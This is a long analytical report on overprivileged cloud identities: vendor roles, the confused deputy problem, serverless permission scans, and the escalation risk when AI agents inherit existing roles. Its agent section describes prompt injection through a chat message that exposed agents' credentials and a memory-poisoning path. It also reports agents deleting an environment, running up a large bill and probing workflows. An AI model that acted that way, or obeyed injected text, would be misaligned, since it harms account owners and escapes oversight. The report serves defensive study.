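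Defenders of the measure have some good replies. Unit 42 argues that permissions people don't need day to day make it easier for an intruder to move around. An intruder can use a permission that its owner has forgotten, and the owner would lose little if it were removed. Shea makes a similar argument about whole identities. A security team may face a flood of escalation alerts, and deleting the unused identities among them removes those paths without anyone having to analyze each one. Removing everything unused will also sometimes close a route that nobody has documented yet, which scanners for known escalation methods can't do.

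Unit 42 found that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations, but that figure doesn't show how often attacks depended on unused permissions. When Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, listed such weaknesses for Help Net Security, he included excessive permissions, reused passwords, shared accounts and missing second factors.

Looking for unused permissions works best when combined with a test of what the permissions allow, as in Tenable's figure for critical identities that have gone unused for 90 days. If 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions and 37% of those are inactive, deleting the inactive ones would still leave about 41% of the remaining non-human identities with such permissions. Programs use these identities, so reducing their permissions means finding out what each program needs.

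## Roles given to outside vendors

Outside vendors use some of the machine identities in an account. Businesses hire these vendors to monitor their machines, collect their logs or reduce their cloud bills, which requires access to the account. In AWS, the customer usually grants this access by creating a third-party integration role, which the vendor's own AWS account can take on.

### How a vendor enters an account

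AWS explains the arrangement with a fictional vendor, Example Corp, which a customer hires to track its cloud spending:

1. Example Corp gives the customer its AWS account number, a list of the permissions it needs, and an identifier that is unique to this customer, called an External ID.
2. The customer creates a role. The role's trust policy names Example Corp's account and requires the External ID.
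3. The customer gives the role a permissions policy.
4. The customer sends Example Corp the role's full name.
5. When Example Corp needs to work in the account, it sends AWS a request with the role's name and the External ID.
6. AWS checks that the request comes from Example Corp's account and that the ID matches, then returns temporary credentials.

The customer doesn't have to share a password or key with the vendor. But the trust policy in this example covers Example Corp's whole account, so Example Corp decides which of its employees and programs can use the role. Datadog points out that an intruder who takes over a vendor's account can probably reach the same data as the vendor.

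In AWS's example, the customer gives Example Corp read-only access to every resource in the account, which is broad access for a company that only tracks spending. A customer might do this by attaching AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy. That policy lets the vendor read the files in the account's storage buckets, and Datadog treats it as broad data access when testing virtual machines.

### The confused deputy

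A vendor's software can access many customers' accounts, so an attacker may be able to trick it into accessing the wrong one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

Suppose a hospital gives Example Corp a role that doesn't require an External ID. An attacker signs up as an ordinary customer of Example Corp and, when the website asks which role to use, enters the name of the hospital's role. Example Corp's account sends AWS a valid request to use that role, and AWS grants it. Example Corp then shows the hospital's data on the attacker's dashboard, although the attacker hasn't broken into either organization.

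The trick fails if the hospital's role requires an External ID. Example Corp's software sends the ID for the attacker's customer account, which doesn't match the one in the hospital's trust policy, so AWS refuses the request. This protection works only if Example Corp assigns the IDs itself, because an attacker who could choose an ID could enter the hospital's. AWS doesn't treat External IDs as secret and shows them to anyone allowed to view the role. An External ID doesn't protect the hospital if an intruder takes over Example Corp's systems, which hold every customer's ID.

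Datadog found in 2024 that 2% of integration roles didn't enforce an External ID. It counted a role as enforcing one if the role's trust policy compared the ID with an expected value in any of three ways. One of them allows wildcards, so a policy that accepted any ID would also count.

The 2% also covers only the customers' side. *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, by the security-testing company Praetorian, reports on 90 vendors. Of these, 37% had not implemented the External ID correctly, and another 15% handled it properly on their web page but didn't validate it on their servers. A hospital that required an External ID could still have been exposed through about half of these vendors. Praetorian tried to contact all the vulnerable vendors, so some have probably fixed the problem since. Even so, the true share of roles open to this trick is probably higher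 than 2%.

### Datadog's scan of vendor roles

Datadog identified vendor roles by comparing trust policies with a public list of known vendor AWS accounts. It added some vendors missing from the list and excluded consulting companies. The scan would therefore miss small vendors that nobody had listed, as well as consultants, who may have very broad access.

Organizations had an average of 10.2 integration roles (median 3), belonging to an average of 2.4 vendors (median 2). The average number of roles was well above the median because a minority of organizations had a great many. These were probably companies with dozens of AWS accounts, since a vendor typically needs a separate role in each account.

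Datadog describes 10% of the integrations as "dangerously overprivileged", meaning the vendor could read all the account's data or take over the account. Only takeover is relevant to privilege escalation, and Datadog doesn't report it separately, so the share of integrations that allow it could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. Datadog also doesn't publish the permissions it looked for in vendor roles.

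Other data don't clearly show how the 10% divides between account takeover and broad data access. Among the AWS machines Datadog studied, broad data access was about six times as common as escalation, which would suggest that takeover accounts for a small part of the 10%. But an older study of vendor roles by the cloud security company Wiz found the two risks in nearly equal shares of organizations.

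"Overprivileged" is also a strong word for some of these roles. A backup service has to read the data it copies, and a scanner that looks for exposed medical records has to read the data it searches. A break-in at either vendor would be very damaging, but the customer can't necessarily reduce the role's permissions without giving up the service.

Datadog is itself a vendor that connects to customers' AWS accounts, and it doesn't say whether it counted its own roles. If it did, and those roles have narrow permissions, the overall rate would understate the rate among other vendors' roles. If every organization in the sample used Datadog, each vendor had the same number of roles, and none of Datadog's were dangerous, Datadog would account for one vendor in 2.4, and the rate among other vendors' roles would be about 17%.

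### From one role to a whole organization

If each role independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, an organization with three roles has a 27% chance of having at least one dangerous role. With 10 roles, the chance is 65%.

Real vendor roles are not independent, because a vendor normally gives customers a setup template that creates the same role in every account. An organization with 10 roles from two vendors may have only two different policies. If all of a vendor's roles are alike, the exponent in the formula should be the number of vendors:

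| Organization | Every role independent | Each vendor's roles identical |
|---|---|---|
| 3 roles from 2 vendors | 27% | 19% |
| 10 roles from 2 vendors | 65% | 19% |
| 10 roles from 5 vendors | 65% | 41% |

Customers sometimes edit the templates, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. For an organization with the median number of roles and vendors, that range is narrow, roughly a one-in-five to one-in-four chance, but this estimate includes roles that can only read data.

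If a vendor with 5,000 customers includes a dangerous permission in its default role template, most of those customers will probably have a dangerous role. The share of organizations affected therefore depends heavily on which vendors are popular.

### Tenable's figure for outside accounts

Tenable reported in 2026 that 53% of organizations have "external accounts capable of assuming critical excessive permissions". The figure includes any organization with at least one such account, even if nobody has used the access. Tenable seems to use "critical" to mean administrator access or the ability to escalate to it, so a role that can only read data probably doesn't count.

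The 53% is therefore surprisingly high compared with Datadog's 10%. Even if every role in the 10% allowed takeover, an organization would need about seven independent roles to have a 53% chance that at least one allowed it. If only 3% of roles allowed takeover, it would need about 25.

The results probably differ partly because Tenable counts more kinds of outsider. Tenable gives partners, suppliers and contractors as examples, whereas Datadog looked for known software vendors and excluded consultants. A contractor may well need administrator access to build a company's cloud systems, and the company can easily forget to remove it afterwards. Tenable's customers may also be larger than Datadog's, or Tenable's test for "critical" may be looser than it appears.

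Tenable also found that 14% of organizations expose more than three quarters of their cloud resources through these outside accounts. If "critical" means control of an AWS account, the other 39% must mostly be organizations with several accounts, where the outsider can take over one or more accounts but not most of the company's systems. Otherwise, some "critical" permissions fall well short of full control. In both cases, the 53% doesn't measure how many organizations an outsider could take over completely.

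### Wiz's earlier study

A much higher figure comes from Wiz's *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access to all their cloud*, written after the discovery in December 2020 that intruders had reached customers of the software company SolarWinds through its updates. Wiz examined more than 1,300 AWS accounts and over 40 popular vendors. It found that 76% of organizations had at least one vendor application that allowed a complete account takeover, and that 82% gave vendors wide read access. Only 4% had no vendors.

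The word "unknowingly" in the title comes from a separate finding. When Wiz showed its customers the results, over 90% of the security teams said they hadn't known about the permissions.

Most of the gap between Wiz's 76% and Datadog's 10% comes from the unit of count. Wiz counted organizations, which had an average of 5.2 vendors each. If vendors were independent and every organization had that average number, a 24% chance of takeover per vendor would be enough to produce the 76%:

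1 − (1 − 0.24)^5.2 ≈ 0.76

The share of organizations affected also depends on how many vendors they use. With the same 24% chance per vendor but only 2.4 vendors per organization, as in Datadog's sample, about 48% of organizations would be affected.

That still leaves a gap between 24% and Datadog's 10%, even though Datadog's figure includes data access. Some of the gap may arise because one figure counts vendors and the other counts roles. For example, if a company has a harmless log collector in 50 accounts and a dangerous deployment tool in one, half of its vendors are dangerous but only one of its 51 roles is.

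Wiz and Datadog also tested roles differently. Wiz's software accounted for known escalation paths, denials, conditions and organization-wide policies, which is more thorough than matching a list of permissions. However, Wiz judged each vendor by the default permissions it saw across several customers, so that one customer's mistake wouldn't count against the vendor. A customer who had narrowed a role apparently still counted as exposed. Datadog describes its result as a property of the integrations it found, which suggests that it tested each customer's actual role.

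Vendors may also have improved between the two studies, perhaps partly because Wiz named some of them. But the studies used different units, tests and samples, so their figures can't show whether vendors improved.

### What vendors ask for by default

Wiz's results for vendors are more informative than its headline, because they show what the setup templates contain:

| Default permissions | Vendors requesting them | What they allow |
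|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | 25% | Reading most of the data in the account |
| Extensive write permissions | 15% | Changing resources that are in use |
| PutRolePolicy | Over 10% | Adding a policy to a role |
| AddPermission for Lambda functions | 3 vendors | Changing who can run or update a function |

PutRolePolicy leads to full control most directly. Unless the customer restricts which roles the permission covers, the vendor can add an administrator policy to its own role. AddPermission takes more steps. A Lambda function has a policy that lists who may run or change it. A vendor with AddPermission can add itself to that list and then replace the function's code to gain the function's permissions.

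Vendors usually have an ordinary reason for requesting these permissions. AddPermission, for example, lets a vendor set its function to run whenever a new file arrives in a bucket. Wiz recommends limiting the permission to functions whose names begin with the vendor's name, and to triggers from the storage service. With these limits, the feature still works, but the vendor can no longer take over the customer's other functions.

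Spot, a service that starts and manages machines for its customers, requested more than 100 permissions by default, including PutRolePolicy. The monitoring company New Relic recommended ReadOnlyAccess because it was easy to set up, although Wiz concluded from New Relic's documentation that the product needed only metadata, such as the names and settings of resources. Both companies published instructions for narrowing their roles, but Wiz found that most customers had kept the defaults.

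This is good evidence that templates were an important source of dangerous roles at the time. It doesn't show what share of them came from templates, because Wiz excluded permissions that individual customers had added. A vendor that corrects its template protects new customers immediately, but existing customers usually have to update their own roles. Wiz warns that narrowing a role can interrupt the vendor's service, so many customers probably don't change a role that works.

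### No trend since 2024

Datadog has not published newer figures to replace its 10% and 2%. The findings that Tafani-Dereeper lists from the 2025 edition don't include vendor roles, and Datadog gives no figure for them in the November 2026 edition. KBI.Media's *Datadog’s 2025 State of Cloud Security Report Reveals Increased Data Perimeters Adoption* (2025), a company announcement, mentions the "potential of overprivileged third-party integrations" but gives no number.

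The 2026 edition reports that 55% of organizations had a data perimeter in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. A data perimeter is a set of rules that admits only requests from trusted accounts or networks. It doesn't necessarily restrict vendors, because a vendor that has taken on a role acts as an identity in the customer's own account. A bucket policy that admits every identity in the customer's organization therefore admits the vendor too.

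## Serverless applications in public code

Unlike security vendors, academics rarely have access to live accounts. Polinsky, Datta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grasp* that companies advertise what they have built with serverless functions but keep the applications private. Researchers therefore mostly scan code that developers published on GitHub. Serverless applications suit this approach because the Serverless Framework, a popular deployment tool, uses a configuration file that lists an application's functions and can also list their AWS permissions.

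Researchers who have both the code and the policy can compare what a function is allowed to do with what it actually does. The code also shows permissions that a function needs but rarely uses, which activity logs can miss. Researchers can also report problems to the developer. Polinsky and colleagues reviewed four applications by hand, and three of the owners acknowledged the problems. In one application, a platform for training neural networks, all eight functions had full access to both data stores. A policy based on the code needed to allow only seven of the 16 possible connections between functions and data stores, and the owner tightened the original policy.

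The drawback is that nobody knows how many of these applications are running, though some are clearly real. One of the overprivileged applications that Polinsky and colleagues found belongs to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The two largest scans considered only repositories with at least ten stars, and some evidence suggests that this lowers their rates. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) scanned 812 repositories that use another deployment tool, Terraform, and found a strong positive correlation between a repository's stars and its use of recommended security settings.

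### How PrivLess infers what a function needs

The most detailed of these scans is the one by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who collected their 789 AWS applications, with 1,293 functions, in October 2025. Their tool, PrivLess, works in four steps:

1. It reads the configuration file to find the functions and the permissions that the developer granted to each.
2. It follows each function's code, including any modules the function calls, and lists the requests it can send to AWS.
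3. It looks up which permission each request needs.
4. It subtracts the needed permissions from the granted ones. Whatever remains is excess.

The third step is harder than it sounds. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Least-Privilege Identity-Based Policies for Lambda Functions in Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, attributes the difficulty of writing narrow policies to AWS's poor documentation. In *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services*, Gill, Dietl and Tripunitara (2023) determined by experiment the minimum permissions needed for 707 kinds of request across five AWS services. They also checked two repositories and two complete serverless applications, and found that the vast majority of the published policies granted more permissions than necessary.

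PrivLess combines five sources of evidence by weighted vote. AWS's official list of permissions and the annotations in its development kits count for three points each, the usual naming convention for two, and text searches and handwritten rules for one each. A permission with at least four points gets a "high" confidence rating. For example, the request "getObject" suggests a permission called GetObject by the naming convention (two points), and AWS's official list contains that permission (three points), so it is rated "high". A sixth source, AWS's ready-made policies, helps rule out implausible combinations of services.

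The tool then drops any inferred permission that the developer didn't grant, assuming that the application already works. It also keeps a granted permission that it can't match to a request if the function uses the same service, no other function in the application appears to need the permission, and the type of access fits. For example, a function that only reads data can't keep an unexplained permission to write.

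### Excess permissions in 47.7% of applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. These results cover all kinds of permissions, so most of the excess is unrelated to privilege escalation.

The true share could be higher. A wildcard is an asterisk that stands for many names, so "s3:\*" grants every action in AWS's storage service. Of the 184 applications that used wildcards to grant actions, PrivLess found excess permissions in only 59.2%, or about 109, and none in the other 75. At most 20 of those 75 used only narrow wildcards, such as one for all actions beginning with "Batch". The other 55 or more granted every action in a service, or in all services, which hardly any program needs. Counting those 55 as having excess permissions would raise the overall share to about 55%. The second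 correction may partly explain why PrivLess didn't flag them, because it can keep a permission whose type of access the tool doesn't know.

PrivLess can also mistake needed permissions for excess ones. In one case study, the 18 functions of a photo-management application share 29 permissions, seven of them for Amazon's image-recognition service. PrivLess found no code that used those seven, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta treat them as left over from a feature that was removed or never built. But the seven may well be necessary, because they also write that the application uses that service to identify faces and passes AWS connections between modules in a way PrivLess can't follow.

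The same application shows a problem with the paper's percentages. Removing seven of its 29 permissions is a 24% cut, and so is the drop from 522 (18 × 29) to 396 (18 × 22) when permissions are counted separately for each function. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report 95.8% because they compare the 522 grants across all functions with the 22 different permissions that remain. Their headline finding that developers could remove 99.65% of permissions uses the same kind of count. That figure would still be about 96.5% if the functions needed ten times as many permissions as reported, because wildcards make the number granted so large. The published reductions are much less reliable for small applications without wildcards.

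### Wildcards and unrestricted access

Wildcards can apply to actions, to resources or to both. The table shows how many of the 789 applications used each kind. An application can appear in more than one row.

| What the wildcard covers | Actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 (1.3%) | 354 (45%) |
| Everything in one service | 163 (21%) | 154 (20%) |
| Names that begin the same way | 20 (2.5%) | 253 (32%) |
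| Any of these | 184 (23%) | 630 (80%) |

Some resource wildcards are unavoidable because AWS offers no way to limit certain actions to particular resources. A restaurant-ordering application in the study needs one such action to record its performance. Combining action and resource wildcards is more worrying, and 166 applications (21%) did so. The most common form, in 114 applications, allowed every action in a service on every resource. The danger depends on the service. An intruder allowed every action in the storage service could steal or delete every file in the account, while one allowed every action in AWS's permissions service could take over the account. Wildcards were most common for storage and database services.

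Seven applications, 0.9% of the sample, had a policy that allowed every action on every resource. This is administrator access, so an intruder in any function with that policy would control the account. Datadog similarly found that under 1% of AWS virtual machines had administrator access, though its figure counts machines rather than applications.

Polinsky and colleagues found even fewer cases in 2021. Only two policy statements in the 731 applications they examined allowed every action on every resource, so at most two applications had such a statement. The difference between two and seven is small enough to be due to chance, and the two studies searched GitHub differently.

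Developers' habits seem to have changed little between the two scans. In 2021, 90% of applications used a single policy shared by all their functions, compared with 88.6% in 2025. An intruder who breaks into even the least important function gets every permission in the shared policy. If one function manages users, for example, every function in the application can escalate privileges.

Polinsky and colleagues also report that in 30% of applications, every function could reach every data resource. They consider this highly permissive, but the median application in their sample had only one data resource. If an application consists of one function and one database, the function may need that access.

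### Three different shares for escalation

Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that 21.4% of 789 applications had permissions that allow privilege escalation, and that 18.8% had such permissions without needing them. They also write that 93 applications were granted these permissions and 19 required them, and put "18.8%" beside the 93. But 93 is 11.8% of 789, and 21.4% would be 169 applications.

The numbers can't all describe the same sample. Ninety-three is 18.8% of about 495, so one of the figures may come from a smaller set of applications. Without a correction or the underlying data, a reader can only work out what each figure would imply:

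| If this many applications had escalation permissions | Share of 789 | Share with at least one they didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 11.8% | 9.4% to 11.8% |
| 169 | 21.4% | 19.0% to 21.4% |

The last column gives ranges because an application that needs one escalation permission may also have another that it doesn't need. The published 18.8% falls just outside the second range. The safest summary is that about 9% to 21% of these applications had unnecessary permissions that the study classes as escalation permissions.

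### What the keyword rules count

That class is very broad. Yeboah-Duako and Datta sort permissions into categories of attack by looking for words in their names. Any permission to create or update something in Lambda counts as privilege escalation. So does any permission with "assume" or "get" in its name in the service that issues temporary credentials. A further rule covers names that combine a word such as "create" or "attach" with one such as "role" or "group", in any of four services. The published rules would classify these permissions as follows:

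| Permission | Category under the rules | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| lambda:UpdateFunctionCode | Privilege escalation | Replacing a function's code |
| lambda:CreateAlias | Privilege escalation | Giving a version of a function another name |
| sts:GetCallerIdentity | Privilege escalation | Asking AWS which identity one is using |
| ec2:CreateSecurityGroup | Privilege escalation | Creating a set of firewall rules |
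| cloudformation:UpdateStack | Data tampering | Changing a group of resources, possibly including a function's role |

Only the first and last are known steps toward taking over an account, and the rules put the last in another category. Even the first is harmless if the only function it covers has a weak role. The keyword rules, like the list scans described earlier, check neither the target function nor its role.

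Public code often lacks the information needed to find working escalation paths. A configuration file may show that a function can pass any role in the account to a new function, but not whether the account contains a powerful role. The 21.4% is therefore best read as the share of applications with at least one permission whose name suggests escalation. It probably overstates how many could escalate in a typical account. Counting missed permissions such as UpdateStack could raise the figure, but they are likely to be less common in function policies than permission to create or update functions.

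### Do the applications still work?

Removing a permission and running the program is a good test of whether the permission is excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried their reduced policies on 31 functions, of which 29 kept working in an AWS emulator but only 21 kept working on AWS itself.

The result on AWS is more relevant, because real functions have to pass AWS's permission checks. The results table has a separate mark for problems that blocked deployment, so some of the ten failures may not be due to a missing permission. Still, a tool that keeps about two thirds of functions working on AWS isn't ready to rewrite policies automatically, and some of the "excess" in the main results is probably necessary. The test covered only 2.4% of the functions in the study, too few to correct the 47.7% figure.

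Yeboah-Duako and Datta acknowledge several limits. Their tool can't always determine which bucket or table a request will use, because programs often choose it while running. It doesn't account for access granted by a resource's own policy. It also couldn't read the permissions of 19 applications that use default roles defined elsewhere, which are still counted in the total of 789.

### Applications with a working escalation path

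Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, object to measuring excess permissions at all, because a permission the function needs can be just as useful to an intruder for taking over an account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's own results support this, since one of their case studies, a copy of Twitter, needs the PassRole permission.

Liu and colleagues also avoided GitHub projects, which they consider uneven in quality and possibly unrepresentative. They used the official catalogues from which customers of AWS and Alibaba Cloud can install ready-made applications. On AWS they selected 308 applications that customers had deployed more than ten times and that defined their own permissions. On Alibaba Cloud they took all 55. They installed the applications in their own accounts and looked for three patterns:

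- A function can become an administrator directly, for example by taking on an administrator role.
- A function can create or change another function that runs with a stronger role.
- An intruder who controls one account can spread to another through shared code that functions load automatically.

The tool flagged 26 of the AWS applications (8.4%) and two of the Alibaba Cloud ones (3.6%). The developers or cloud providers have confirmed 12 of the 28. One was AWS's own deployment framework, in which six functions shared a role that could take on any other role. Another AWS application, a portal for software developers, had a function that could create new functions and pass them any role. If a customer had installed both, an intruder in the portal could create a function with the framework's role and use it to become an administrator.

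This example shows that whether an application can escalate privileges depends on what else is in the account. The portal is dangerous next to the deployment framework but might be harmless in an account with no powerful role for it to use. Liu and colleagues report that their tool would have missed four cases without the second pattern and seven without the third. If those cases don't overlap, 17 of the 28 applications could escalate directly.

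Even in the direct cases, whether a function can escalate its privileges depends on the account. A function with permission to assume any role can assume only those whose trust policies allow it, and the published algorithm checks the function's permissions but not those trust policies. The 16 unconfirmed applications may therefore include some that can't escalate in most accounts. Selecting applications that define their own permissions also raises the AWS rate, because such applications are more likely to have dangerous ones. But customers had deployed these applications, so the 8.4% is a better guide to live accounts than the keyword figure from GitHub.

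An intruder still has to get into a function first. In *CloudFlow*, Raffa, Blasco and colleagues (2025) looked for ways in by tracing data from outsiders through 104 serverless applications written in Python. They found 11 confirmed flaws that let an outsider inject code or obtain information, so at most 11% of the applications had a confirmed flaw. They didn't test whether the affected functions could be used to escalate privileges, so it's unclear whether the two kinds of weakness tend to occur together.

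### Permissions in build workflows

Researchers have also scanned the permissions of GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs such as testing and deploying code. Each job gets a token for accessing the code repository. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined didn't specify permissions for their token. The paper treats this as granting write access to everything.

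*Granite* (2025), which proposes a way to restrict workflow tokens, explains that a workflow without stated permissions gets the repository's default, which can include broad write access but doesn't have to. The default is set outside the published file, so a scan of the file alone can't determine the permissions of the 71.2% of workflows that state none. The token doesn't give access to a cloud account by itself. But if a company deploys automatically from its repository, an intruder who can change the code there may get it to run with a cloud function's permissions.

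## What the figures imply for an agent given an existing role

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result, until it judges the task complete. An agent needs an identity to work in a cloud account, and people often give it an existing one. The chance that the agent can escalate its privileges therefore depends mainly on that identity's permissions.

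### Where an agent's permissions come from

A coding agent on a developer's laptop can use the developer's own cloud login if the developer lets it. An agent in a deployment pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases new code, uses the pipeline's role. An agent on a virtual machine can use the machine's role, like any other program there. Cloud providers also run agents for customers on services such as Amazon Bedrock, and the customer supplies a role for the service to use.

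Of these four sources, only machine roles have a published escalation rate:

| Source of permissions | Nearest measured population | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's login | Human identities in Tenable's scans | A rate for developers alone, and for escalation alone |
| Deployment pipeline's role | None | Any rate for permissions |
| Role of an AWS machine | AWS machines in Datadog's 2024 study | Data after 2024 |
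| Role for a cloud AI service | Organizations with at least one powerful role of this kind, from Tenable | The share of such roles that can escalate |

Datadog has measured only how pipelines authenticate. In 2026, 54% of organizations that used GitHub Actions with AWS relied entirely on short-lived credentials, up from 37% in 2024. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief, but they don't change the permissions of an agent inside the pipeline.

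### The role of an ordinary AWS machine

In 2024, 2.8% of the AWS machines in Datadog's study could escalate to administrator access, and under 1% already had it. An agent whose role resembles that of an average AWS machine has a roughly 3% to 4% chance of holding administrator access or a known path to it, depending on whether the 2.8% includes machines that already had it.

This estimate could be too high or too low. If Datadog's scan missed 30% of the machines that can escalate, the 2.8% should be 4%. If the scan ignored denials in other policies, the true rate is lower. The 2.8% figure is also two years old and covers only AWS. In the same study, 13% of Google Cloud machines combined the default service account with an unrestricted scope, so an agent there probably had a greater chance of being able to escalate.

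The chance also grows with the number of agents. If a company gives ten agents ten unrelated roles, each with a 3.5% chance, there is a 30% chance that at least one agent can take over an account.

Neither Tenable's 52% for non-human identities nor Unit 42's 99% can replace the 3% to 4%. Tenable's figure depends on an unpublished severity score, and Unit 42's counts any unused permission.

### Developer logins and deployment roles

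An agent given a developer's login probably has riskier permissions than one given a machine's role. In Tenable's 2024 data for AWS, critical permissions were about seven times as common among human identities as among non-human ones. Tenable suggests this may be because developers create machine roles from templates with already limited permissions. People's permissions, by contrast, have to cover whatever they might work on.

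If the same ratio held for escalation, between 20% and 28% of human logins could take over an account. This is a rough guess because Tenable's severity score also reflects access to data, and its human identities include administrators, who are supposed to have full control. Its 2026 figures also reverse the order, with non-human identities having the higher rate. Still, many developers need to start machines and functions that run with their own roles, which is half of a common escalation path.

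The same problem is worse for deployment roles. Datadog writes that pipelines "usually hold broad deploy permissions", though it gives no percentage. A pipeline that releases new serverless functions has to pass roles to them, so it can escalate if it can pass an administrator role. Some pipelines also create roles and write their policies, so they can create an administrator role unless something caps what those policies can grant.

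### Roles for AI services

Tenable (2026) found that 18% of organizations have roles with "critical or high excessive permissions" that AWS's AI services can assume. Thirteen percent of organizations have such a role with critical permissions, the category closest to escalation because the report describes it as administrator access or the ability to reach it. An organization counts even if no agent has ever used the role.

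The problem probably affects more than 18% of the organizations that use these services. Tenable (2025) found that only a quarter of AWS customers had set up SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models. In Datadog's data, 13% of organizations used AI models hosted on AWS in September 2025, and 21% did a year later. If a third of the organizations in Tenable's sample had ever set up an AWS AI service, 54% of that third would have a role with critical or high permissions, and 39% would have one with critical permissions.

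The finding still doesn't give the chance that a particular AI role is dangerous. If each organization in that third had five independent AI roles, a rate of 39% would imply that about 9% of the roles were critical. If every organization in the sample had five, the 13% would imply about 3%. Many of the roles are also unrelated to agents, because SageMaker uses them for notebooks and training jobs.

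Tenable also found that more than 70% of the default roles for SageMaker and Bedrock agents were inactive, and warns that intruders could use these abandoned roles. A more ordinary risk is that someone setting up a new agent finds an old role that already works and selects it without checking what it allows.

Defaults from older services can also carry over into AI services. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?*, which draws on two years of data, compares the arrangement to a Jenga tower, with each new service resting on the settings of the one below. Tenable measured two such defaults:

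- Of the organizations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google Cloud's notebook service, 77% had at least one notebook with the default Compute Engine service account.
- Of those that had set up SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full control of the notebook's operating system.

The Google Cloud default is more relevant to escalation than root access is, because that service account often has the editor role on the whole project. Root access gives control of one machine but does not add to the role's cloud permissions. Both figures cover only organizations that use the notebook service in question, and count any with at least one affected notebook. Since 20% of Google Cloud customers had set up Workbench, the 77% amounts to about 15% of all Google Cloud customers. Tenable's press release gives the figure as 77% of organizations, without limiting it to Workbench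 users.

Unit 42 examined a default made specifically for agents. AWS offers a starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and the toolkit can create an agent's role automatically. Unit 42 found that the role's permissions covered AgentCore resources across the whole account. An intruder who controlled one agent could use them as follows:

1. Download the packaged software of another agent.
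2. Find the identifier of that agent's memory in the files.
3. Use the identifier to read the agent's conversations or plant false information in its memory.

An agent with the role could also send code to any of the account's AgentCore code interpreters, which run programs for agents. Each interpreter has its own role, and the code runs with that role's permissions. If those permissions exceed the agent's, the agent has escalated its privileges.

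AWS told Unit 42 that customers should never use these automatically created roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AWS narrowed AgentCore's default role sometime between June and late September 2026. Unit 42 does not say how many working agents have the broad version. Neither Datadog nor Tenable has published the share of agents' roles that can escalate privileges.

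### What staff say about agents' access

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 52% of organizations reported using workload identities for their agents, 43% reported using shared service accounts, and 31% reported using the identities of human users. These shares add up to 126%, which means many organizations use more than one kind of identity. The answers are fairly credible because staff who set up agents probably know which kind they chose.

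Answers about how much access agents have are weaker evidence, because few people know everything a role allows. In the same survey, 74% said agents often get more access than they need. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders, 70% of whom said AI had more access than a human in the same role. It also reports 4.5 times as many security incidents at companies whose AI systems have excessive permissions. This doesn't show that the permissions caused the incidents, because companies that use AI more heavily may have more of both, and a company may decide its permissions were excessive only after an incident.

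### What changes when an agent holds the role

A role's permissions are the same whoever holds it, but an agent may be more likely than an ordinary program to use the dangerous ones. An intruder usually needs a software flaw to make a program do something it wasn't written to do. An agent acts on the text it reads, so anyone who can add to that text, for example through a web page or chat message, may be able to redirect it.

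Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on AgentCore in October 2026, without attacking a real company. According to Cornelißen, one chat message to a publicly reachable agent was enough to obtain the agent's AWS credentials. Those credentials gave the researchers access to the source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. Getting in through a chat message was the only new part, since broad permissions are a familiar problem. AWS doesn't consider this a vulnerability, and obtaining the credentials this way has been harder since February.

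An agent can also try many actions quickly. Datadog describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that spent ten days in 2026 probing large open-source projects for weak GitHub workflows. It ran its own code in most of its targets and took over one repository completely. A company's agent normally doesn't set out to break in, but if someone misleads it, or if it keeps looking for ways around an obstacle, it can test far more permissions than an employee would have the patience for.

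An agent may also use permissions that its human predecessor never used. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) reports a scan, done with the security company Cyera, of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. The workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days, or about 60 of 1,500 each. An agent that takes over a worker's access also gets the other 1,440, but not the habits and caution that kept the worker from using them.

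Oso's scan is good evidence that people have a great deal of unused access, but it covered people's use of business applications, not agents' use of cloud roles. Oso also reports that 31% of workers can change or delete sensitive data. That figure is a better measure of the damage an agent could do by mistake than of its ability to escalate its privileges.

### Two incidents without escalation

The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, deleted and recreated an environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption at AWS. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and attributes the outage to a "misconfigured role". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer involved was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro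 by default asks for authorization before acting.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The role allowed the deletion, and, if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but a person might not have chosen to delete the environment. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference later disappeared. None of these accounts describes escalation, and the engineer's role already had enough permissions to cause the outage.

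In the other incident, in May 2026, an agent with direct access to AWS was supposed to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent started five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894. Cross doesn't mention escalation either. But if the agent could also have passed an administrator role to those machines, it could have taken over the account.

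Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These cases can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran without causing damage.

### The case that most roles are safe

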